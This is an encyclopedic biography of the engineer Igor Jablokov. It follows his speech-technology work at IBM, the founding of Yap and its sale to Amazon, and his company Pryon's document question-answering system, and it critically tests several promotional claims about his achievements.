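# Igor Jablokov: his career from IBM speech technology to Yap and Pryon

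## Education and speech technology at IBM

Igor Jablokov (born 1975) is an American engineer and entrepreneur who has spent most of his career on software that handles human language. He worked at IBM on speech recognition, which turns speech into text, and then co-founded Yap, a speech-recognition company that Amazon bought in 2011. He later founded Pryon, an artificial intelligence company in Raleigh, North Carolina, where he is chairman and Chris Mahl is chief executive.

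Jablokov spent his early childhood in Greece. He told Business North Carolina (*The journey, ambitions and counsel of AI pioneer Igor Jablokov*, 2026) that his family moved to the United States when he was four, but Brown writes in *Driven to Innovate*, a profile in the magazine of the University of North Carolina (UNC) at Charlotte, that he lived on the island of Poros for his first six years. He took a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at Penn State, moved to IBM's campus in Charlotte, and earned an MBA through UNC Charlotte's evening programme. Business North Carolina and UNC Charlotte's *Igor Jablokov '00* date the MBA to 2000, while Brown gives 2001.

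His starting date at IBM is less certain. Business North Carolina says he started in 1996 and spent just under a decade at the company. The Org's *Igor Jablokov*, a profile on a site that compiles company organisation charts, lists him there from January 1993 to December 2006. Every job in that profile starts in a January and ends in a December, so probably only the years were known and the months were filled in. He turned 18 in 1993, and he held as many as three jobs at once to pay for college. A student placement or part-time job at IBM would explain the earlier starting year, but no source confirms one, so 1996 is the safer date for the start of his full-time career.

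He began as a research engineer at IBM Microelectronics, the company's chip business, according to the Potomac Institute's *Igor Jablokov*. Conferences and institutions usually print official biographies like this one from text that he or his company supplies. By March 2004 he was director of embedded speech, meaning speech software small enough to run inside a phone or a car, and a program director in IBM's Pervasive Computing division, which made software for such devices. In January 2006 he was program director of multimodal and voice portals. A multimodal interface accepts and returns information in several forms, such as voice, keys and a screen, in one interaction.

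### How speech recognition worked

A speech recogniser of the early 2000s cut a digital recording into overlapping slices, about a hundred a second, and reduced each slice to a few dozen values describing how the energy was spread across low and high frequencies. An acoustic model, trained on many hours of transcribed speech, then scored how well each slice matched each basic sound of the language. A pronouncing dictionary listed each word as a sequence of those sounds.

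Sound alone leaves a lot of ambiguity ("Boston" and "Austin" are close over a bad microphone), so the recogniser also needed some expectation about what people would say. Developers could supply this as a grammar, a closed list of permitted phrases. Or they could use a statistical language model, which assigns a probability to any string of words on the evidence of a large body of text. In either case the program searched for the words that maximised

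$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{words}) \times P(\text{words})$$

where the acoustic model and dictionary supply the first factor and the grammar or language model supplies the second. Under a grammar, the second factor is zero for every phrase that the developer left out.

Small grammars suited small devices because the search was short, but users had to know the right phrases. In *IBM Talks Up Natural Speech Software*, Boulton (2006) described drivers memorising exact commands to choose a radio station or get directions. The article also reported that IBM had added statistical language modelling to version 4.4 of Embedded ViaVoice, its recogniser for devices, so that people could phrase a request as they liked. Jablokov spoke at the launch, though most of the work he had been promoting until then relied on grammars.

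### XHTML+Voice

That work centred on XHTML+Voice, or X+V, a language for writing web pages that people could operate by speech as well as by hand. X+V combined three existing standards. XHTML, a stricter form of HTML, described what appeared on the screen. VoiceXML, which developers already used for automated telephone services, described the spoken dialogue: the prompts, the expected answers, and what to do when an answer made no sense. XML Events linked the two by specifying which piece of dialogue should run when a particular event occurred at a particular place on the page.

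*Adding Voice to XHTML* (McCobb and Kusnitz, 2005), by two engineers in IBM's Pervasive Computing division, gives a small but complete example, a travel form with boxes for the departure city and destination. The visible part of the page is an ordinary form, and the page's header holds a VoiceXML form with two matching fields, each with its own prompt and a grammar of seven American cities.

When the page finishes loading, the browser registers a "load" event, and the XML Events markup starts the voice form. The browser asks aloud where the user would like to leave from. If the user says "L.A.", the recogniser finds that phrase in the grammar, where a tag converts it to "Los Angeles", and stores the result in the first voice field. An X+V element called sync then copies it into the departure box on the screen. Sync also works in the other direction, so if the user types "Boston" into the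 destination box on a keypad, the browser copies it into the second voice field. VoiceXML prompts only for empty fields, so a user who types early enough never hears the second question. Someone who says "Denver", which is not among the seven cities, gets the hint "For example, say New York." Once both fields are full, the voice form emits a "done" event, and a short script writes the two cities on the page.

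In its answers to developers' questions, IBM explained that an application received spoken input as if the user had typed or selected it. A company could therefore add voice to an existing web form without rebuilding the software that processed it.

X+V competed with Speech Application Language Tags (SALT), which Microsoft backed. McCobb and Kusnitz argued that SALT scattered the dialogue through scripts that became unmanageable as an application grew, and that it left developers to catch every error themselves. VoiceXML had default error handling, and developers could keep a dialogue for collecting a date or a ZIP code in a separate file and reuse it. McCobb and Kusnitz were arguing for their employer's product, but they conceded that tools for generating SALT code might ease the reuse problem.

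### The Opera browser and the VoiceXML Forum

Ordinary browsers ignored the voice markup, so IBM needed one that could run it. IBM, Motorola and the Norwegian browser maker Opera Software had submitted X+V to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, in late 2001. In July 2002 IBM and Opera announced a joint multimodal browser, with a test version due that autumn. Opera Software (2002) gave the example of a factory worker who asks about inventory aloud, hands free, and gets the answer as text or graphics. A year later IBM released a toolkit for writing X+V pages. Olavsrud (2003) reported in *IBM Takes Wraps Off Multimodal Toolkit* that it included a simulator built on Opera 7.

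Jablokov became a public face of the project in March 2004, when Opera announced that its next desktop browser would include Embedded ViaVoice. In Opera Software's *Opera Sings with IBM's Speech Technology* (2004), he predicted that the combination of speech with other input would come first to PCs and soon afterwards to mobile phones and handheld organisers. Opera 8 was released on 19 April 2005. Users could control the browser with spoken commands and have documents read to them, but only in English and only on Windows 2000 and XP, according to Opera Software's *Speed, Security and Simplicity* (2005). A dialogue like the travel form worked only on sites whose owners had written one. The test versions had been downloaded nearly a million times, but it is unknown how many of those users turned on the voice feature.

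The same 2004 Opera announcement also called Jablokov chairman of the VoiceXML Forum, an industry body that AT&T, IBM, Lucent and Motorola had founded in 1999 to promote VoiceXML. He succeeded Bill Dykas in about 2003, judging from Speech Technology Magazine's *VoiceXML Forum Adds New Leadership*, an undated notice that describes the Forum as four years old. By December 2005 Ken Rehor of the software company Vocalocity was the newly elected chairman, according to TMCnet's *VoiceXML Forum Applauds W3C's Decision to Include Speaker Identification and Verification* (2005).

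VoiceXML did well in those two years. In March 2004 W3C made version 2.0 a Recommendation, its term for a finished standard, and *W3C Finalizes Internet Voice Standards* (Taft, 2004) reported the Forum's count of more than 10,000 VoiceXML applications in use. How much credit the chairman deserves is unclear, because under a 2001 agreement W3C led the technical development, while the Forum handled education, certification and liaison. The chairmanship did matter to IBM, however. *Now Hear This* (InternetNews, 2004) reported that the Forum took over stewardship of the X+V specification in February 2004, so an IBM manager chaired the body in charge of a language that IBM was promoting against Microsoft's.

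Jablokov described where he thought this technology was going in an October 2005 podcast with the blogger Niall Kennedy. He brought a Samsung phone running a prototype of IBM's multimodal browser, which took search queries for Yahoo! Local, a directory of nearby businesses, and returned results that the user could navigate by voice. The two also discussed dynamic grammars, which a program builds from data it has just fetched. Kennedy's *Igor Jablokov interview on multimodal search* gives the example of a driver who asks the car for urgent e-mails. The system retrieves them and builds a grammar from the senders' names, so it has only a handful of names to tell apart. This avoids the main weakness of a fixed list without requiring a large statistical language model or the hardware to run one. Kennedy wrote that many of these technologies would not be mainstream until 2008 or 2010.

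W3C's *Team Comment on the XHTML+Voice Submission* warned at the outset that the patent terms might keep X+V from becoming the basis of a standard, because IBM and Motorola offered licences on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms rather than free of charge. Both companies switched to royalty-free licences in 2003, but W3C never made X+V a Recommendation. Its working group went on to a looser design, which Speech Technology Magazine's *Opening the World of Multimodality* illustrates with an online ordering application. In that example, a separate program called the interaction manager sends instructions to a web browser and a voice browser and collects the user's input from each. The new design kept IBM's idea of writing the visual and spoken parts separately but dropped the single combined page.

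### Was it the first multimodal browser?

UNC Charlotte's official biography, *Igor Jablokov*, credits him with leading the team that "developed the world's first multimodal Web browser". Researchers had built such browsers years earlier. *A multimodal browser for the World-Wide Web*, by Novick, House and colleagues at the Oregon Graduate Institute, described SLAM, a system that added spoken language to Mosaic, the browser that first made the web popular. Users could combine speech with pointing and clicking, and the recogniser could run on another machine across the network. House submitted his master's thesis on the system, *Spoken-Language Access to Multimedia (SLAM)*, in July 1995, seven years before IBM and Opera announced their project. *WebGALAXY*, by Lau, Flammia and colleagues at MIT, described a web interface that combined spoken questions, typed questions and ordinary links. Even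 dynamic grammars had a precedent. *A WWW Browser Using Speech Recognition And Its Evaluation*, by Kondo and Hemphill, described a Texas Instruments browser that built a new grammar from the link text of every page it opened.

A narrower claim might be accurate, for instance that IBM and Opera made the first X+V browser, or the first commercial browser to bring multimodal web pages to a mass audience. Even then, many people share the credit. Rod Adkins, who ran Pervasive Computing, spoke for IBM in the 2002 announcement, which does not mention Jablokov. Eugene Cox, the division's director of mobile solutions, spoke for the toolkit in 2003. Opera supplied the browser. The Cover Pages bibliography lists editors from IBM, Motorola and Opera for versions 1.0 and 1.2 of the X+V specification, but not Jablokov. He may well have managed the IBM product team by 2004, but the surviving announcements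 do not show who led it at the start.

His patents are better evidence that he contributed to the technology. *Displaying speech command input state information in a multimodal browser* (Cross, Hollinger and colleagues, 2015) lists Jablokov among eight inventors. The method shows an icon for the type of speech command, with the text of the command beside it. The patent continues an application from September 2005, when he was still at IBM. Other patents from the same group cover changing an application's behaviour, or the speech engine's settings, according to the user's location. His co-inventors include Charles Cross and Gerald McCobb, two of the X+V editors.

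IBM no longer owns most of this work. It transferred speech patents to Nuance Communications, a speech software company that Microsoft bought in 2022. Patent Leaderboard's *Igor Roditis Jablokov* now lists ten of his patents under Microsoft and one under IBM. He never worked for Microsoft, so the ten are almost certainly the multimodal patents it acquired through Nuance. A US patent normally lasts twenty years from its first filing, so the one on speech command icons should have expired in September 2025.

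### The "precursor to Watson"

The official biographies also claim that Jablokov led the team that designed "the precursor to Watson", the IBM computer that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The wording varies by source. The Org's profile says his team "invented" the precursor, Business North Carolina lists the Watson project itself among his assignments, and Brown writes only that he worked with the group for the project that eventually became Watson.

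David Ferrucci and his colleagues at IBM Research began DeepQA, the project that produced Watson, in 2007, and described the machine in *AI Magazine* in 2010. Jablokov had left IBM before the project began. Penn State's *Igor Jablokov* dates his departure and the founding of Yap to 2006. According to Brown, he left frustrated by the company's resistance to his idea for a voice assistant.

DeepQA had a predecessor, PIQUANT, from his time at the company, so the dates alone do not rule out the claim. PIQUANT was a system for answering questions from collections of text, and a four-person team at IBM Research had worked on it for six years. But it was a research project in text search and language analysis, with published papers from researchers such as John Prager and Jennifer Chu-Carroll. Jablokov's documented jobs were in a product division that sold speech software. Watson did not use speech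 recognition on the quiz show, since it received the clues as electronic text.

The phrase may refer to something looser. IBM later used the Watson name for a range of products, including speech-to-text services, and Jablokov's speech work could count as a forerunner of those. He may also have had some undocumented contact with the question-answering researchers, which would fit Brown's milder version. IBM's published account does not support the claim that he led the design of the quiz machine's precursor, and the claim would need a named project, with dates and colleagues, to be credible.

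## Yap and its sale to Amazon

Jablokov founded Yap in Charlotte in 2006 with his younger brother, Victor. Igor was chief executive and Victor was chief operating officer. Igor had failed to interest IBM in a voice assistant, and according to Penn State's biography, he left the company because he was impatient with the gap between inventing AI technologies and selling them. He told Allam, a reporter for the North Carolina news site WRAL TechWire, that he wanted control over the timetable because he thought AI running on remote servers was closer than IBM believed.

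The idea for the first product came from their sister. Jablokov recalled in a November 2007 interview, Services Mobiles' *Here are 4 questions to Igor Jablokov Ceo Yap*, that she had started commuting to university and she and her friends were texting while driving. The brothers wanted to let people speak a message and have it appear as text.

Charlotte Magazine's *Ear Peace* dates the launch to May 2006 and puts the start-up costs at about $1.5 million, funded by local angel investors. The first patent application was filed a month before the launch and lists only Victor as inventor. The full application, filed a year after the first, adds Igor and Marc White of Boca Raton, Florida. Igor's official biography at the Aspen Security Forum, a national security conference, mentions neither Victor nor White.

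Yap's early platform relied almost entirely on IBM's speech technology, according to Opus Research (2010), a speech-industry analyst firm. Jablokov argued that good recognition came from constant use, testing and refinement rather than from any particular engine, so Yap could change engines later.

In 2007 Yap appeared at TechCrunch40, the first start-up conference run by the technology news site TechCrunch. According to the podcast newsletter Fund Build Scale, Jablokov spoke into a flip phone on stage, and the system transcribed his words and read them back in a synthetic voice. Duryee (2011) recalled in *Amazon Has Acquired Yap* that the idea of talking to web services seemed a little far-fetched then, because wireless networks were slow, few people owned smartphones and there were hardly any app stores.

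Yap had planned a public test soon after the conference but kept the service closed while it negotiated with phone companies and web portals that wanted to distribute it. Students tried it in the meantime, and one used it as a spellchecker because saying a difficult word and waiting a couple of seconds was easier than opening a computer. Yap released the commercial version in April 2008, according to Adweek's *Yap Gets $6.5 Million to Grow Speech-to-Text Platform*.

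Yap raised the $6.5 million in June 2008 as its Series A, its first large round from venture capital funds. SunBridge Partners led the round, joined by Harbert Venture Partners, Pittco Capital Partners and existing individual investors. Business North Carolina says that Amazon also invested in Yap before buying it, but Yap's own funding announcement does not name Amazon, and no other account of the company mentions such an investment. Jablokov said in 2007 that a former head of business development at Amazon sat on Yap's board, which might explain the claim.

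### How the system worked

*Hosted voice recognition system for wireless devices* (Jablokov, Jablokov and White, 2013), a patent that continues the 2007 application, gives the fullest description of the system. The phone did very little, and its program, Yap9, showed nine squares matching the number keys, each standing for a contact or a web service.

The user held down a key, spoke and let go. The phone then sent the recording and the key's number to Yap's server over its data connection. The server immediately returned a unique code as a receipt and processed the speech separately, so the phone did not have to keep a request open. The server converted the audio into a format the recogniser could use and looked up what the user had assigned to the key. If key 1 was assigned to text messages, the recogniser transcribed whatever the user had said. If key 2 was assigned to local search, the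 server collected or generated a grammar for that service, and the recogniser matched the speech against it.

A transcribed message went through a series of filters. One turned "one hundred forty seven" into "147", and another could rewrite ordinary words in text-message spelling. An advertising filter searched for words that could carry ads, so "coffee" might become a link to Starbucks. The phone used its receipt to retrieve the finished text for the user to check and send.

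If the user corrected the text first, the phone sent the correction back with the same receipt. Yap could then compare the recogniser's output with what the user had meant. It planned to use these pairs to measure accuracy and collect typical messages, which was how Jablokov meant the system to improve with use. Such a collection is valuable because a statistical language model trained on newspapers will predict teenagers' text messages poorly.

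Yap designed part of its system to work around the phone companies. Websites normally keep track of a visitor with a cookie, a small piece of data that the server sends in the header of its reply. Mobile carriers often stripped out unfamiliar headers, so Yap put the session code in the body of the reply, and the phone added it to the address of every later request.

The design let people dictate messages without the fixed grammars Jablokov had promoted at IBM, and the server could hold a far larger vocabulary than a phone. Jablokov and colleagues wrote in the patent that the server would recognise speech with "conventional, but powerful" algorithms, not new ones. Their main claim covers an arrangement in which the device identifies the selected application and the server picks a recognition technique to suit it.

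The Oregon browser SLAM could run a recogniser on another machine across a network in 1995, so the technique was at least twelve years old by 2007. Yap may have been early in using it to offer free-form dictation to ordinary phones. The Aspen biography calls Yap "the world's first high-accuracy, fully-automated cloud platform for voice recognition". Whether it was the first "high-accuracy" service depends on what level of accuracy counts as high, and the biography gives no figure.

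### Automatic transcription and its customers

VentureBeat (2008) reported that Yap was entirely automated, while its competitors Jott and PhoneTag employed human transcribers. Human transcription adds labor costs with every message and requires a stranger to listen to each one. An automated service is expensive to develop but costs very little per additional message, so a phone company could offer it to millions of subscribers. The drawback was accuracy, particularly for voicemail, where callers mumble, give names and telephone numbers, and don't adjust their speech for a machine.

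In 2009, Yap hired Jeff Adams, who had worked for years on Dragon, the dictation software sold by Nuance. According to a profile on Canary Speech's blog, he assembled a team of 12 speech scientists who, within two years, beat all competitors on an unbiased test set and matched a rival that used transcribers abroad. The profile gives no error rates and does not identify the test.

The usual measure would be word error rate:

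$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{wrong words} + \text{missing words} + \text{extra words}}{\text{words actually spoken}}$$

Yap's publicity used the sample message "I am running 30 minutes late - start the meeting without me", which has 11 words. A recogniser that writes "13" for "30" makes one error in 11 words, or about 9%. A typist who leaves out "the" has the same error rate, but only the wrong number would mislead a reader. Even if Yap matched the error rate of human transcribers, its mistakes could therefore have been more harmful than theirs.

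By March 2010 Yap was selling speech recognition to other companies as a cloud service. Microsoft used it in Talk to Text, an application that let Sprint subscribers dictate texts and e-mails on BlackBerry phones. Speech Technology's *Microsoft Uses Yap's Speech Cloud for Voice Messaging* reported that the connection took "just a few lines of code", though the article closely follows Yap's announcement. Opus Research found Microsoft's choice curious, because Microsoft already owned Tellme, a speech company with its own BlackBerry software. It reasoned that each family of speech tasks, such as turning spoken words into texts or e-mails, needs its own solutions. In 2008, Victor Jablokov had told VentureBeat that Tellme required set forms of speech and Yap did not.

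Jawbone used the service in an iPhone messaging app, according to Speech Technology's *Jawbone Selects Yap Speech Cloud For Voice Messaging App*. Yap also transcribed voicemail for Sprint, and Duryee reported that the company's software shipped on most of Sprint's Android phones. Yap's own voicemail app never left private testing.

### The sale

Amazon found Yap while looking for help with a secret project. Stone (2021), in *The Über Product Manager*, the first chapter of his book *Amazon Unbound*, traces the project to late 2010, when an executive named Greg Hart showed Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, Google's voice search on an Android phone. On 4 January 2011 Bezos proposed in an e-mail that Amazon build a $20 device that would be controlled entirely by voice and do its computing in the cloud. Hart took charge of the project and looked for speech companies to buy. Nuance had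 already bought the leading American ones, so his team tested the remaining start-ups by asking them to make the Kindle book catalogue respond to speech. Yap was the first of these that Amazon bought. The purchase is better evidence of Yap's quality than the Canary Speech profile, because Amazon was spending its own money.

Jablokov was trying to raise a second round of venture capital at the time. He told Allam that once funds began offering terms, Amazon and Google "jumped tracks" and wanted to buy the company instead. He is the only source for Google's interest. His backers wanted a win because other companies in their portfolios had suffered in the 2008 downturn. He told Business North Carolina that he had thought of IBM or Google as likely buyers and that Amazon "didn't even register". His surprise is easy to believe, because Amazon's executives refused to tell Yap's executives what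 they would be working on.

On 8 September 2011 Yap merged with Dion Acquisition Sub, a shell company with no business of its own that Amazon owned. Buyers often use shells to merge with a target, and here the public filing named only the shell, not Amazon. Olivarez-Giles (2011), in *Is Amazon looking to take on Siri with takeover of Yap?*, reported that the combined company then went back to the name Yap Inc. Amazon was determined to keep the purchase quiet. At an industry conference in Florence around that time, one of Hart's engineers insisted that Yap's staff pretend not to know him.

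Yap shut down its voicemail service on 20 October. Boulton (2011) reported in *Amazon Buys Yap, Joining Apple, Google in Speech Recognition* that CLTBlog, a local site in Charlotte, discovered the purchase after learning that the service was closing. Its blogger Justin Ruckman found the merger filing, which did not mention Amazon but gave Dion's address as 410 Terry Avenue in Seattle, one of Amazon's headquarters buildings.

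Duryee credited CLTBlog with making that connection, GeekWire credited *The Atlantic*, and Olivarez-Giles credited both. The news spread on 9 November, and Duryee independently confirmed the sale the same day. Amazon did not answer reporters' questions.

Stone puts the price at around $25 million. Duryee had reported that Yap raised about $10 million in all, so it sold for roughly two and a half times what investors had put in. Tellme, which raised about $263 million and sold to Microsoft for around $800 million, did only a little better by that measure. Yap was a small purchase for Amazon, though Jablokov called the deal "most lucrative", which may well be true for the founders.

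Stone writes that Amazon dismissed Yap's founders, while Jablokov told Business North Carolina that the sale set him free and that he had no interest in staying. Both accounts could be true if Amazon had no job for him and he did not want one. He did not work on the device that became the Echo.

### What Amazon kept

The Echo, a speaker that answers spoken questions through the voice assistant Alexa, reached its first customers in November 2014. The Aspen biography says Yap's inventions served as "the nucleus" for Alexa, Echo and Amazon's television device, Fire TV, and a newer version calls Yap "the foundation for Alexa". Journalists have repeated the claim, with Fortune (2023) calling Yap the skeleton on which Amazon built Alexa.

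Stone gives most of the credit to Yap's employees. He writes that Amazon discarded much of Yap's technology but kept its speech scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who formed the core of a new research office there. They then helped develop the software that turned customers' speech into text.

Yap's technology was probably a poor fit for Amazon's device, which had to hear someone across a room, because Yap had built it for people who spoke directly into a phone. Sound in a room bounces off the walls and ceiling, so the microphone picks up the same word eight or nine times at slightly different delays, as Adams explained in PM Network's *Alexa* (2019). Amazon flew his team to Seattle without telling them why, and explained the project in a room with locked doors and closed blinds. He first replied, "I'm sorry, it can't be done." Hart's team told him to hire more people and take as long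 as he needed.

Adams built a group of 60 scientists and engineers, five times the size of his team at Yap. They spent nearly a year developing ways to separate speech from echoes and background noise. They spent another year collecting realistic speech to train the recogniser, renting spaces around the country and paying temporary workers with different accents to read scripts at various distances from a microphone. The voice technology took three years to develop. PM Network estimates that it cost more than $200 million, at least eight times the price of Yap.

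Speech recognition was only one part of Alexa. The Echo's voice came from Ivona, a Polish company whose software read text aloud. The headline of Hoffman's (2023) interview with Jablokov, *The man behind Alexa's voice*, therefore credits him with another company's work. According to Stone, Amazon bought Ivona a few months after Yap, although the purchase did not become public until January 2013. Amazon also bought Evi, a British company with a system for answering questions in ordinary language. Stratechery's *Amazon Reportedly Acquires Siri-Like Evi App* gives the reported price as $26 million, almost exactly what Yap had cost. Other teams at Amazon designed the speaker and wrote applications for timers, music and weather.

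Yap's patent resembles Alexa in that both have a simple device send speech to a server that does the difficult processing. But Amazon did not need Yap to suggest this arrangement, because Google's voice search was already on the phone that Hart showed to Bezos. The idea of a talking assistant did not come from Yap either, though Jablokov had the same ambition. In 2007 he predicted that a child would one day ask a phone why the sky is blue and hear the answer a second later.

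The strongest case for Yap is that its scientists led the work on Alexa's speech recognition. The Echo would have been useless without it. Jablokov deserves some credit as chief executive of the company that brought them together, but Adams deserves more. *Jeff Adams Led the Team That Built Amazon Alexa* (2017) credits him in its title, though even he has said that he did not invent Alexa. The case is weaker for Fire TV, which is mainly a device for streaming video and would work without speech. Canary Speech lists it among the products of Adams's team at Amazon, so Yap's connection to it is also through the people who worked there.

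Penn State's biography makes the strongest claim, that Yap's technology is now in "billions" of Alexa, Echo and Fire TV devices. PM Network put sales of Alexa-enabled devices at over 100 million in 2019, and Amazon counted about 600 million in early 2025. Jablokov's sister is also named Alexa, but he told Business North Carolina that this was "just a coincidence".

### Amazon's "first" AI purchase and Apple's Siri

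The official biographies also call Yap Amazon's first AI-related acquisition. But Amazon's search subsidiary A9 had bought SnapTell two years earlier, in 2009. SnapTell's software identified a book, CD or DVD from a phone photo of its cover, and image recognition is as much a part of AI as speech recognition. The claim may exaggerate something true, since Stone describes Yap as the first company Amazon bought for the Alexa project.

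The claim about Siri, Apple's voice assistant, is even weaker. Business North Carolina says that Yap's system became the basis of both Alexa and Siri. Fund Build Scale says that Jablokov was secretly working with Apple on a prototype of Siri when he appeared at TechCrunch in 2007. The episode notes for Triangle Tweener Talks, a podcast on which he was a guest, also mention secret work with Apple.

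Siri came out of research at SRI International, a Californian research institute. The start-up that developed it was founded in December 2007, and Apple bought the company in April 2010. Both Stone and The Next Web's *Amazon snaps up speech tech firm Yap* (2011) state that Siri's speech recognition came from Nuance. The Next Web added that Siri's real value lay in turning natural phrases into commands, which was not Yap's speciality.

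Jablokov may still have shown Apple a prototype of some other voice product. In the 2007 interview he said that iPod product managers had complimented Yap's interface, so he evidently had some contact with people at Apple. But he has not produced a document or named a colleague at Apple who could connect that contact with Siri. Amazon had owned Yap for almost four weeks when Apple introduced Siri on the iPhone on 4 October 2011.

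## Pryon: product, funding and change of leadership

After the sale of Yap, Jablokov mentored other founders, held two fellowships and studied AI. He founded Pryon in 2017. He told Business North Carolina that the basis for the company was a dream, which he had made notes on after waking.

Jablokov wanted to solve what he calls "knowledge friction". In a letter that Pryon published in September 2023, he defined it as the disconnect between "buried, high-value content" and the people who need accurate information quickly. An engineer might spend an hour looking for a torque setting in a scanned manual, or give up and ask a colleague. Jablokov argued that cloud storage and mobile devices had made this worse, because organisations now kept far more material than their staff could search. Staff also had no equivalent at work of the smart speakers that answered their questions immediately at home.

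### From voice assistant to knowledge management

Pryon's first product was closer to an office version of Alexa than the letter suggests. In 2018 Jablokov would say only that it was a cloud-based voice platform that used machine learning, according to Hypepotamus' *Enterprise AI Startup Pryon Closes $20M Series A*. A year later VentureBeat described a voice-based agent that fetched answers and documents from a company's various applications. By 2021 Pryon had shifted its emphasis to the documents. Jablokov told Allam that Pryon had "found the intersection between artificial intelligence and knowledge management" (storing, finding and sharing what an organisation knows). That year the company launched its first commercial product, which read a customer's documents and supplied answers to the customer's existing chatbots and assistants.

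The change was probably a shift in focus rather than a fresh start. GleanMark's trademark listing *Pryon Incorporated* shows that Pryon applied in January 2018 to register its name for services including information retrieval and answering "general human queries".

His most important recruit was David Nahamoo, who had spent 36 years as a scientist at IBM and had been interim general manager of its speech business. Nahamoo joined in 2018 as chief technology officer and, according to NYU Tandon's *Dr. David Nahamoo Joins Pryon as Chief Technology Officer*, also became head of research and development. Jablokov had met him at IBM and credited him with recruiting Pryon's best researchers. Pryon emphasized its staff's past employers, linking the team to Alexa and Watson in 2019 and also to Siri by 2023, although Jablokov's own links to all three are looser than that implies.

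### How the system answers a question

Georgia-Pacific, which makes paper and building products, was using Pryon's software by January 2021 to help staff find safety information in its factories. Suppose that a worker there asks, "What do I do before I pull a stuck log out of the debarker?", the machine that strips bark from logs. (The question and the manual in this example are invented.)

Pryon's software has to take in a customer's documents before it can answer questions about them. SiliconANGLE's *Pryon raises $100M to help enterprises build AI assistants with their data* (2023) lists PDFs, slides, web pages, audio and video among the formats it accepts. Optical character recognition turns scanned pages and handwritten forms into text, and speech recognition transcribes recordings. Layout also matters, because a figure in a table can't be interpreted without its column heading.

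The software then splits each document into passages. If a passage is too long, the relevant sentence is hard to find among irrelevant ones. Making passages too short may separate an instruction such as "lock the power supply" from the heading that names the machine.

Next comes the index. A language model converts each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning, and later converts the question in the same way. A common measure of how well a question *q* matches a passage *p* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

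$$\text{similarity}(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

The value is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The worker's "stuck log" can therefore match a manual's "jammed material", even though the phrases share no words. Keyword search is often better for part numbers and error codes, so many systems use both methods and merge the results.

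The software ranks the passages and keeps the best few. In a company, it must also discard any passage the user is not allowed to read. It must do this before writing the answer, because a summary can reveal the contents of a confidential file even if the user never opens it.

The last step can take two forms, and Pryon (2023) offered both. An extractive system copies the relevant words from the document. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software gives the question and the retrieved passages to a large language model, an AI system trained on a great deal of text, and tells it to answer from those passages. The worker might then read, "Switch off the debarker, lock its power supply and wait for the drum to stop", with a link to the manual. Jablokov told Axios, in *Raleigh AI startup Pryon raises $100 million*, that his system always showed the exact page and highlighted the words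 it had used. According to an older description of the platform by Pryon, customers could also choose the length of the answer, with shorter ones for voice, and whether to display a confidence score.

RAG is easier to keep up to date than a language model trained on the plant's manuals. When the safety department changes a procedure, the software only has to index the new document and remove the old one, and nobody has to retrain the model.

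### Where such systems fail

Each step in producing an answer can introduce errors. If a system finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and its language model answers correctly from that passage 95% of the time, a worker gets a correct, properly supported answer to about 85.5% of questions (0.90 × 0.95). That rate is good for an office help desk but worryingly low for work with heavy machinery.

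Some failures come from the document library. The debarker's manual may be missing, or the plant may have kept the old procedure alongside the new one. Others come from retrieval, for instance when the best match describes a similar machine with a different shutdown sequence. Even when given the right page, a language model can omit the instruction to wait for the drum, or combine two procedures into one that matches neither. Extraction prevents invented wording but can still leave out a warning in the next paragraph.

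Pryon went too far in its 2023 announcement when it promised that answers were "always anchored to ground truth" and that its approach avoided the potential hallucinations, or fabricated statements, of general language models. Retrieval makes fabrication less likely but does not eliminate it, and an accurate quotation from an obsolete manual is still wrong. The link to the source is a more useful safeguard if the worker opens it. A confidence score can also help if the software gives no answer when the score is low.

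Pryon's accuracy figures come from the company itself. In November 2021 it advertised "unmatched accuracy", and it said in a later release that clients could triple their accuracy by automating answers from existing content. If accuracy means the share of questions answered correctly, it can triple only from a starting point of a third or less, so the improvement depends as much on the old system's accuracy as on Pryon's.

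### Patents

The company has patented several parts of the process. Trea's *Vaibhava Goel* lists one Pryon researcher's patents, including one from 2023 on preparing documents for question answering and two from December 2024, on summarising unstructured documents and on using their visual structure to find answers. Patent Leaderboard's *Vaibhava Goel* adds two from 2025. US 12,353,409, granted on 8 July, covers improved document processing and information retrieval. The other, granted seven weeks later, covers a system for answering "relational" questions, which ask how things are connected, such as which machines use a particular valve. One passage may not contain the whole answer to such a question. The system answers along two paths, at least one of which uses BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

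IPqwery's *Pryon Incorporated* lists 34 patent records, but this overstates the number of inventions because it includes international applications and filings for the same work in more than one country. Prosecution Insights' *Document Pre-Processing for Question-and-Answer Searching* shows that by April 2026 an examiner at the US patent office had issued a final rejection of a follow-up to the 2023 patent, for obviousness and overlap with an existing patent. Pryon can still appeal or pay for another round of examination.

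Jablokov is named as an inventor, with Nahamoo and others, on the 2023 patent on preparing documents. Patent Leaderboard's *David Nahamoo* lists a second patent from that year, "Intelligent document system", with only three inventors, Nahamoo, Jablokov and Clifford Pickover. Jablokov's part in the broader platform is harder to judge because the application for it, *DOCUMENT PROCESSING AND RESPONSE GENERATION SYSTEM* (Nahamoo, Jablokov and colleagues, 2021), lists twenty inventors. The patents are good evidence that Pryon did its own research, but they do not show how often its inventions give the right answer, because patent examiners assess whether an invention is new.

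### From question answering to "AI memory"

Robbie Allen, a technology entrepreneur in North Carolina, told Business North Carolina that Jablokov was describing the basic concept of RAG before researchers introduced it in 2020. Allen's example was asking an AI for a product's sales that month, which would normally require looking up figures in a database, whereas RAG usually retrieves passages of text. Systems such as IBM's PIQUANT had also answered questions from collections of documents long before 2020. The new element that year was combining a search system with a language model that wrote the answer, and training them together.

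Pryon deserves credit for selling the retrieval half of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) early. Its November 2021 announcement, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, described "information retrieval for question answering": software that enriched a customer's documents and let people or other programs query them. It did not mention a language model that composed answers. By September 2023 Pryon was offering RAG alongside extraction, so it already had a working document system when customers suddenly wanted to use language models with their own files.

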